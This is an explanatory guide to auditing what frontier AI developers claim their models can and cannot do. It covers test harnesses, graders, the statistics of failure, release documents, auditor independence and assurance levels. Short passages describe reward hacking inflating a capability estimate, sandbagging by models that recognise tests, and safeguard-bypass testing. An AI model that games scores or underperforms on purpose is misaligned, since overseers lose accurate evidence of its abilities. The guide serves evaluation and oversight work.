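# How to Audit an AI Model's Capabilities

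## What a capability audit is and what it has to settle

A capability audit checks what a company says its AI model can or cannot do. Companies that build large AI models (developers) usually publish a release document, such as a system card, model card or risk report, with each new model. It describes the model's test results and what the developer concludes from them, for instance that the model can do a day's work on a software project, or that it cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The auditor finds out whether the evidence supports these capability claims for one model at one release. The auditor may be internal (a separate team inside the developer) or external (an outside body).

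Capability auditing is a young practice. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Its call for comments ran until the end of March 2026. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field still had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

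### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer (one whose models are at or near the state of the art) as evaluation and verification by an auditor with deep access to information the developer has not published. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Under these definitions, running a public test on a public chatbot is an evaluation but not an audit, although people often call any outside test of a model an audit.

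Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for audits by outside bodies, and they want these audits to cover the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A capability audit is narrower and examines only claims about what the model can do. A developer's own staff can also carry one out, as long as they are independent of the people who built and tested the model.

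Terminology varies between documents, so an auditor has to check what each writer means. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks for a model. According to a footnote, others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" only for the testing activity as a whole.

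In an invented example, a developer releases Model M and reports in the release document that it solved 31 of 100 tasks in a private cyber-attack test suite, with one attempt at each task. The developer concludes that the model is below the company's threshold of 50%. Running the 100 tasks was an evaluation. Confirming that the count was 31 and that Model M was the model tested would be verification. An audit also has to establish whether a score of 31 in this suite is a good reason to treat the model's capability as below the threshold.

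### How a test produces a score

Early tests of language models were mostly questions with answers to mark, but current ones usually give the model a job to do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which the model has to fix a security flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. The job, together with its starting files and its rule for success, is called a task, and a collection of tasks is called a test suite.

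A model by itself only produces text. Software called the harness sends it the instructions, lets it open and edit files and run commands, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the model finishes or runs out of budget. The budget may be a limit on attempts, time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A grader then scores the work. In the login example, one grader is a program that submits an empty password and checks that the system rejects it. Another is a second AI model that checks the repaired code against a written list of criteria. The task score is a pass or a fail, or sometimes a weighted mark, and the suite score is typically the share of tasks passed.

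The log is the record of every instruction, action, result and stretch of reasoning that the harness captured during the run. It can differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, a model ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

The number of attempts changes the meaning of the score. A model that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. A business that wants a reliable assistant cares about the chance of succeeding every time, while an attacker who can keep trying cares about the chance of succeeding at least once. The developer's figure for the invented Model M is based on one attempt per task, so it does not give the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts.

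### Why a score is not yet a capability

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a capability as a "measurement construct", an abstract concept, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody can measure directly. Testers observe a score and infer the capability from it, and they can overestimate or underestimate the capability.

A capability estimate can be too high. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.4, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that the model could complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model used shortcuts that earned the score without the skill. When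 METR counted only the successes without reward hacking, the estimate dropped to about 6 hours.

A score can also be too low. When the UK government's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its simulated cyber-attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that testers describe such a result as performance under that harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. Faulty tasks also lower scores. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

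A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. "Capture the flag" exercises, where players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, are a common test of hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, says reviewers have to ask whether these exercises test real attack skills or only skill at puzzles. Reviewers could not answer that question from the score alone, even if the score were perfectly accurate.

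### Why "it cannot" is harder to support than "it can"

If a model breaks into a test system, and auditors can see from the log that it took no shortcut, then it can break into systems of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought the ability out, for example. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their best evidence is a pair of results for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. On a suite that asked it to exploit a common type of memory error, the model at first succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team built a better harness, and the same model reached 71% with one attempt and 100% with several, so the original 5% was not an upper bound on its ability.

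Repeated failure can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance of 520 straight failures is 59%. A model without the ability would fail every time, so this result barely distinguishes the two. When $p$ is one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 0.5%, so 520 straight failures are strong evidence that the model does not succeed that often.

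Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out in general for tests that try to provoke harmful outputs, and the reasoning carries over to other rare successes. If a procedure produces a false success with probability $\varepsilon$, then one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by $1/\varepsilon$, which is a factor of 50 when false successes occur in one case in fifty. For a failure, what counts is how well the procedure tells the two kinds of model apart. Let $q_1$ be the chance that it gets a success from a model with the ability, and $q_0$ the chance that it gets one from a model without it. After $n$ independent failures the odds change by

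$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. One failed try with a method that nearly always works on capable models can therefore give as much evidence as thousands of failed tries with a method that rarely does.

This gives more support for concluding "cannot" than Barnett and Thiergart allow, but how much more depends on $q_1$, which auditors usually have to estimate by judgement for a new model. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) can fail 520 times because of one decision, in which case the failures provide little more evidence than a single failure would.

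An auditor can realistically check only a bounded version of the claim, which is that people with a given level of skill, tools and money could not get the model to do the thing. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle support this claim for misuse by humans, if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. They don't think tests could support a similar claim about a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no tester found.

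The developer's conclusion about the hypothetical Model M is the harder kind. If the 31 successes are genuine, the model can do at least that much. The claim that it falls short of 50% depends on what caused the 69 failures.

### What depends on the result

The Frontier Model Forum describes a common two-stage process. Developers first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a level at which it could contribute to severe harm, such as by giving substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it does, they have to add safeguards (training to refuse, filters, monitoring), test whether those work, and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. If it doesn't, the second stage may never happen. A developer that wrongly concludes a model is below the threshold can therefore end up selling a dangerous model without the protections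 its own policy requires. The opposite mistake is less serious, but it delays a product and blocks legitimate users. The Forum singles out tests with results close to a threshold as worth repeating.

Outside checks have already changed model releases. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed.

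### What insiders and outsiders can each do

Much of the evidence stays inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. According to the review, the argument relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the model. The public had only summaries of these.

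An internal auditor can inspect such material directly, question the people who ran the tests, and examine the model while it is still in training. Until recently, outside auditors tended to receive only the final version, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But the internal auditor works for a company that wants to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

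An external auditor has less reason to give in to pressure and can bring methods the developer did not think of. It can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A company's own auditor could not expect rivals to share such information. Internal and external auditors can also build on each other's work. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it had access to the draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

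The line between outside auditors and company staff has started to blur. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving employee-like access, intended to close the gap between what evaluators know and what the company knows. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors the next month, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An audit's assurance level, meaning how much confidence its conclusion deserves, depends on the auditor's access and methods.

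### The steps of an audit

For the invented Model M, as for a real model, the auditor starts by turning the release document into claims precise enough to check, and agrees on independence and access with the developer. The auditor then confirms that the model tested is the one being released, examines whether the tasks and graders measure the ability in question, and reads the logs of the developer's runs for shortcuts, refusals and technical faults. Next, the auditor reruns the developer's tests, then tries to get more out of the model than the developer did (elicitation). Finally, the auditor weighs evidence from outside the test suite, such as staff surveys, trials with human participants and specialists' judgement, before deciding whether each claim holds and reporting the verdict. This order saves work, because rerunning 100 tasks wastes money if the grader marks them wrongly or the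 model is the wrong one.

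## Turning a release document into claims that can be checked

Release documents are long, and much of their content is unrelated to capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and also covers the model's honesty, welfare and political bias. The auditor has to pull out the sentences about what the model can or cannot do and rewrite each one so that evidence could disprove it.

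### Finding the claims

The auditor first lists the conclusions that inform the developer's decisions. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic concludes that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". Anthropic uses CB-2 for the level at which a model could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. It also concludes that the model is not close to substituting for Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers. Both are claims of inability, and both rest on smaller claims elsewhere in the document, such as that the model has few novel ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The auditor lists those claims too.

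Working from the summary alone is risky. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card for the previous pair of models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that Anthropic had disclosed several safety regressions, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contained comparable regressions.

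The auditor also records the document's version and date. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The company replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Anyone working from the first version would have attributed some results to the wrong model or effort setting.

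### Capability, comparison and safeguard claims

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 separates claims about capability under strong elicitation, claims that compare systems under controlled conditions, and claims about the strength of safeguards. Each needs a different test setup, so a result that supports one may provide little evidence about another.

A claim about capability under strong elicitation describes what a system can do when testers set it up to perform its best. OpenAI asks testers to report the harness and tools, the elicitation guidance they followed, the budget, and the tokens, money and time used. If they make repeated attempts, it also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. Testers also have to explain why their setup credibly represents what a capable user would build. A single missing feature can lower the score. For example, GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated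 cyber-attacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant information as a session grows long.

In a controlled comparison, the claim is that one system outperforms another under the same conditions. Testers keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. When METR enlarged the task suite behind its time-horizon estimates and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup so that a change in measurement would not look like a change in ability. But a shared harness can understate the ability of every model in the comparison, and showing that a model is no better than the last one supports the claim that it is below the threshold only if the last one was below it. Some of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 is comparative in this way. Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos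 5.1 equal to or lower than Mythos 5.

A safeguard claim is a claim that a model's safeguards will hold against a particular kind of attacker. To test it, evaluators need the strongest attack that kind of attacker could credibly mount. For example, the UK AI Security Institute used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that applied one method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards to all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied.

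Safeguards change a model's capability scores, though their strength is not itself a capability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the firm Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, the system passed roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's index, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis published scores that blended the two models' answers. Another outside firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, only one of which gave Fable 5 credit for the older model's answers. A buyer might want the blended score, but an auditor asking what the underlying model can do would not.

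### Wording a claim so that it can fail

A testable capability claim specifies the model version, the type of task, the harness, the budget, the safeguards in force, the metric and the threshold. Leaving any of these open lets the developer or the auditor reinterpret the claim after seeing the results.

Even the model version can be hard to identify. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says at the start of its summary of risk findings that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot (a saved version of the model). A few pages later, it explains that several scores on the biological tests came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals were lowering the results. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but the auditor has to write separate claims for the two snapshots or get evidence that the earlier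 one is a fair substitute for the final one.

Thresholds are often harder, because developers define them in ways that nobody can measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The auditor then has to ask the developer for a measurable version, or propose one and get the developer to agree to it.

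One method is to break the threshold into parts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) does this for models that could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It defines material uplift as how much the model increases an adversary's capability beyond what they could achieve with other public tools, such as a web search. It has separate criteria for whether the model gives detailed instructions and for how often users who follow its help would succeed. A model could meet the criteria for uplift and detailed instructions but fail the one for user success.

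Whether a model appears to meet a threshold can depend on how the claim is worded. Anthropic defines CB-2 as the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. One way to measure that is to test whether generalists using the model can match specialists. Anthropic reports a similar exercise, in which five teams had 16 hours to plan, with the model's help, how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. By this test, the model looks close to the threshold, though five teams on one defensive task are limited evidence. Another test is whether experts rate the model's help as comparable to a world-leading expert's,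 the top of Anthropic's five-point scale. Mythos 5.1 falls well short by that test, since the median rating from the biology experts was 2 out of 4 and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model the top rating.

### Choosing which claims to audit

An auditor rarely has time to check every claim, and should start with those where a mistake would change a decision. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning they could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it applies the matching protections. Proving that Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1 would therefore change little. A mistake about CB-2 or automated research would matter more, because Anthropic has concluded that the model does not reach those thresholds.

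A score close to a threshold is also worth checking, because a small grading error could reverse the result. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one long virology task, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. But checking that score would still be a poor use of an auditor's time, because the task bears on CB-1.

Weak evidence is a reason to audit a claim even when the claim is probably true. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, but in its original review it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

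### Fixing the plan before the results

Before seeing any new results, the auditor writes down which tests will bear on each claim, how many runs to do, how to count refusals, broken tasks and shortcuts, and which scores will lead to which conclusion. Otherwise it is easy to find fault only with unwelcome results.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run manipulative influence campaigns. The helpful-only version of the model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets would be simulated, and a reader cannot tell whether it would have raised that objection to a score below the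 range.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Its example answer uses a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices score 60%. A score below 60% counts as strong evidence against expert-level skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work, while a score above 60% is only minor evidence for the skill and calls for more testing. A threshold can therefore be much more informative in one direction than the other, and it is better to establish this before anyone knows the score.

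An auditor can't fix every part of the plan in advance, because drawing out a model's best performance takes trial and error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to apply the same scoring criteria to every model but to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. Evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An auditor can also tune the setup on a few tasks set aside for this purpose, then keep it fixed for the rest.

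### What release documents leave out

STREAM gives an auditor a list of details to look for. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, how testers elicited the model's performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A document earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Information published elsewhere doesn't count. A developer can withhold dangerous details without losing points if an independent body attests in the document that it has seen them. The score reflects only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but they expect much of it to apply to cyber-attack tests too.

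Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the release documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently, though only one initially scored the Gemini tests. All three then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

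Reed and colleagues judged each of 23 criteria by the best example in any of the three reports, and found 16 at least partly met, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, and none specified what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of committing to fixed scores, but they recommend publishing in advance an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, which the developer could later revise.

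The omissions could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format probably explains the apparent lack of progress. In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

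The three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. The results are a poor guide to any one company's reporting today, but they probably made the industry's reporting at the time look better than it was.

Audit cards describe the circumstances of a test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report should state who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest.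 None of the reports stated when its findings would become obsolete, for example after the model is trained further. An auditor should state this for each claim.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found the same weakness in published scores generally. It collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. For 96.5% of the scores, at least one of the minimum settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on output length, was missing. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, the evaluation plan and limits were missing every time. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and test, the developers' entries contained on average 0% of the basic settings and the outside parties' entries contained 17%. No benchmark had a link to a plan registered in advance. The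 study could have missed details that appear only in the text of a system card, so its figures describe what is easy to find in public, and some developers may disclose more.

Release documents can score much higher on broader measures of completeness. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used AI models to score the public documentation of 50 models. It rated the documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80% complete, and that from most other providers below 60%. A document can cover nearly every expected topic and still lack the settings an auditor needs. Some products have no document of their own. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, of 13 AI agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

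### Model M's claim in full

The auditor of the invented Model M compares the developer's claim, which rests on 31 successes, with the parts of a testable one:

| Part of the claim | What the invented document gives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The name "Model M" | The snapshot tested, and whether it is the one on release |
| Task type | 100 private cyber-attack tasks | A sample task, the kinds of attack covered, scores for human experts |
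| Harness | Nothing | Prompts, tools, memory and error recovery |
| Budget | One attempt per task | Tokens, time and cost per attempt |
| Safeguards | Nothing | Which were active, and how many tasks the model refused |
| Metric | Number of tasks solved | How the grader decides, what happens to broken tasks and shortcuts, the margin of error |
| Threshold | 50% | Why 50%, when the developer chose it, and how many attempts it assumes |

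The number of attempts could reverse the conclusion. Suppose Model M has a 5% chance of success per attempt on each of the 69 tasks it failed. With nine more independent attempts at each, it would solve about 25 of them on average, bringing its total above 55. The developer's claim would then hold for an attacker who tries once but not for one who tries ten times.

The auditor therefore proposes this wording for the invented claim: "With refusals and filters disabled, the released snapshot of Model M solves fewer than 50% of the 100 tasks in the private suite when given ten attempts per task, an agreed token limit and the best harness a skilled attacker could reasonably build. A task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds without a shortcut." The auditor adds in the plan that the claim passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 50%, and that it lapses if the developer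 trains the model further.

The auditor sends the developer a list of requests for the missing details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of possible answers, from yes-or-no statements about internal tests to full internal reports with methods, thresholds and results. If the developer in the invented example won't disclose the harness or the state of the safeguards, the auditor can check only the narrower claim that Model M solved 31 tasks in the developer's setup. That claim does not show that Model M is below the threshold.

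## Who audits, on what terms and with what access

Few laws oblige a developer to answer an outside auditor's requests, so the auditor usually gets only what the contract provides. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators negotiate these contracts privately, and the public can rarely see the terms. The auditor should secure its independence before negotiating access, because even full access does the public little good if the developer can suppress the findings.

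### Payment and conflicts of interest

Philanthropists and AI developers fund most outside evaluation of AI. A fee that depended on the result would compromise an auditor, but even a fixed fee creates pressure if the auditor hopes for more work or for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for clients can end up "rubber stamping", as they did in finance before the 2008 crisis. They want no audit firm to rely on any one client for a material share of its revenue. Other fields typically cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor may struggle to stay below that cap.

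Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR relies on donations, though several of the developers it evaluates have given it model access and tokens. Even without charging fees, METR depends on developers, because it can't test an unreleased model unless they share it.

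Individual auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Many people with the right expertise own shares in a frontier developer, and former employees of a private company may find it hard to sell theirs quickly. Because the field is so small, Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor owns no direct stake in the company under audit, but other team members may take part if they disclose theirs. They would also let someone who recently left the company work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit.

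### The right to publish

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some findings secret. Publishing how testers got a model to design a pathogen could help someone do the same, and training details could help a competitor. The contract therefore has to let the developer remove some findings from the public report, but it also has to limit what the developer can remove and let the auditor tell readers about the removals.

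METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much the right to disclose redactions can matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it did so to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that part of the argument is missing, though they can't check that part.

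The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft report. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the developer's responses, so that readers can see its objections and how the auditors dealt with them. They also advise auditors to treat a refusal of access without a good reason as evidence against the claim being audited, as financial auditing standards allow.

### Where an internal auditor reports

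Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit teams independent enough to provide credible assurance by themselves, even when they are separate from product development. An internal audit can still prevent a bad release if its findings reach someone who can stop it. But if the auditor reports to the executive in charge of the launch, that executive can narrow the audit's scope, delay the report or block the auditor's promotion.

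Large companies commonly have the head of internal audit report to a committee of the board, and an AI developer's internal capability auditor needs a similar reporting line. The developer should put that reporting line in writing, along with who can overrule the auditor and whether a release has to wait for the audit. An external auditor can then ask for the internal auditor's reports to the board and compare them with the release document.

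### AEF-1 and the open letter of September 2026

In December 2025, METR, RAND, Transluce, SecureBio and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators must disclose who they are, what they assessed, the limits on their access, any constraints on publication and potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their pay cannot depend on the findings. They choose their own methods and success criteria rather than merely confirming the developer's, and the developer must give them "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question.

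The parties have a lot of room to decide what counts as "sufficient." An evaluation could meet AEF-1's conditions and still use a poor test, so compliance is evidence about the evaluator's position more than about the quality of the work.

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the forum published stricter terms for such arrangements. More than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter has five conditions:

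- Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment contingent on findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them reveal where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can talk to the board without a filter and publish their findings, evidence, methods and terms of access. Redactions are time-limited and only protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
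- Companies can't retaliate, for example through lawsuits, and the funding arrangements give evaluators confidence that an unflattering finding won't end their funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Large consulting firms may find it hard to comply with the ban on other significant business. Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI, so anyone relying on its evaluations would want to know how much of that work involves the developer it is evaluating.

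The forum lists METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are founding members, so their adoption is weak evidence that developers will accept the standard when other evaluators propose it.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends a year inside the company can deserve much more confidence than an equally independent auditor who has three weeks with a chat interface. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference. In the table below, an API is a connection through which the auditor's software sends prompts to the model and receives its outputs.

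| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, reasoning traces, filters on or off, a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, brief attacks on safeguards, interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
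| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff in several departments, power to remove all safeguards | Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests, looking for sandbagging, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
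| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal communications, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, accounting for computing power | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
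| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure, model weights, physical sites at short notice | Several independent audit teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

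Brundage and colleagues consider these cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting intellectual property. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the two higher levels might become feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Someone other than the developer has to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

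Capability audits improve most between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor largely trusts the developer's statements and can miss abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal. An audit at this level is often enough to confirm that a model can do something, but it only weakly supports a claim that it can't. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the developer's tests and sees some of the original logs, which makes it much harder for the developer to publish only its favourable results.

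Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for audits of whole companies. An auditor checking a single claim about a released model does not need to rule out secret training runs elsewhere in the company, so a narrower and cheaper audit could probably provide AAL-2 confidence in that claim. The auditor should then assign the level to the claim, not to the developer.

### What each kind of access adds

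*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. It divides model access into black-box, where evaluators send prompts and see outputs; grey-box, which includes some of the model's internal workings; and white-box, which includes all of them.

**Versions without safeguards.** With a helpful-only model and the filters switched off, a failed task is less likely to be a refusal in disguise.

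Access to several checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model from different points in training, can help an auditor find hidden abilities. If an early checkpoint solves a task and the final model doesn't, later training may have hidden the ability without removing it. An auditor with only the final model would see what looks like an ordinary failure.

**Reasoning traces.** Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Raw traces of this reasoning can help the auditor distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit in capability. Some developers have shown evaluators only selected traces, which are much less useful because the auditor can't look up the trace for a puzzling failure.

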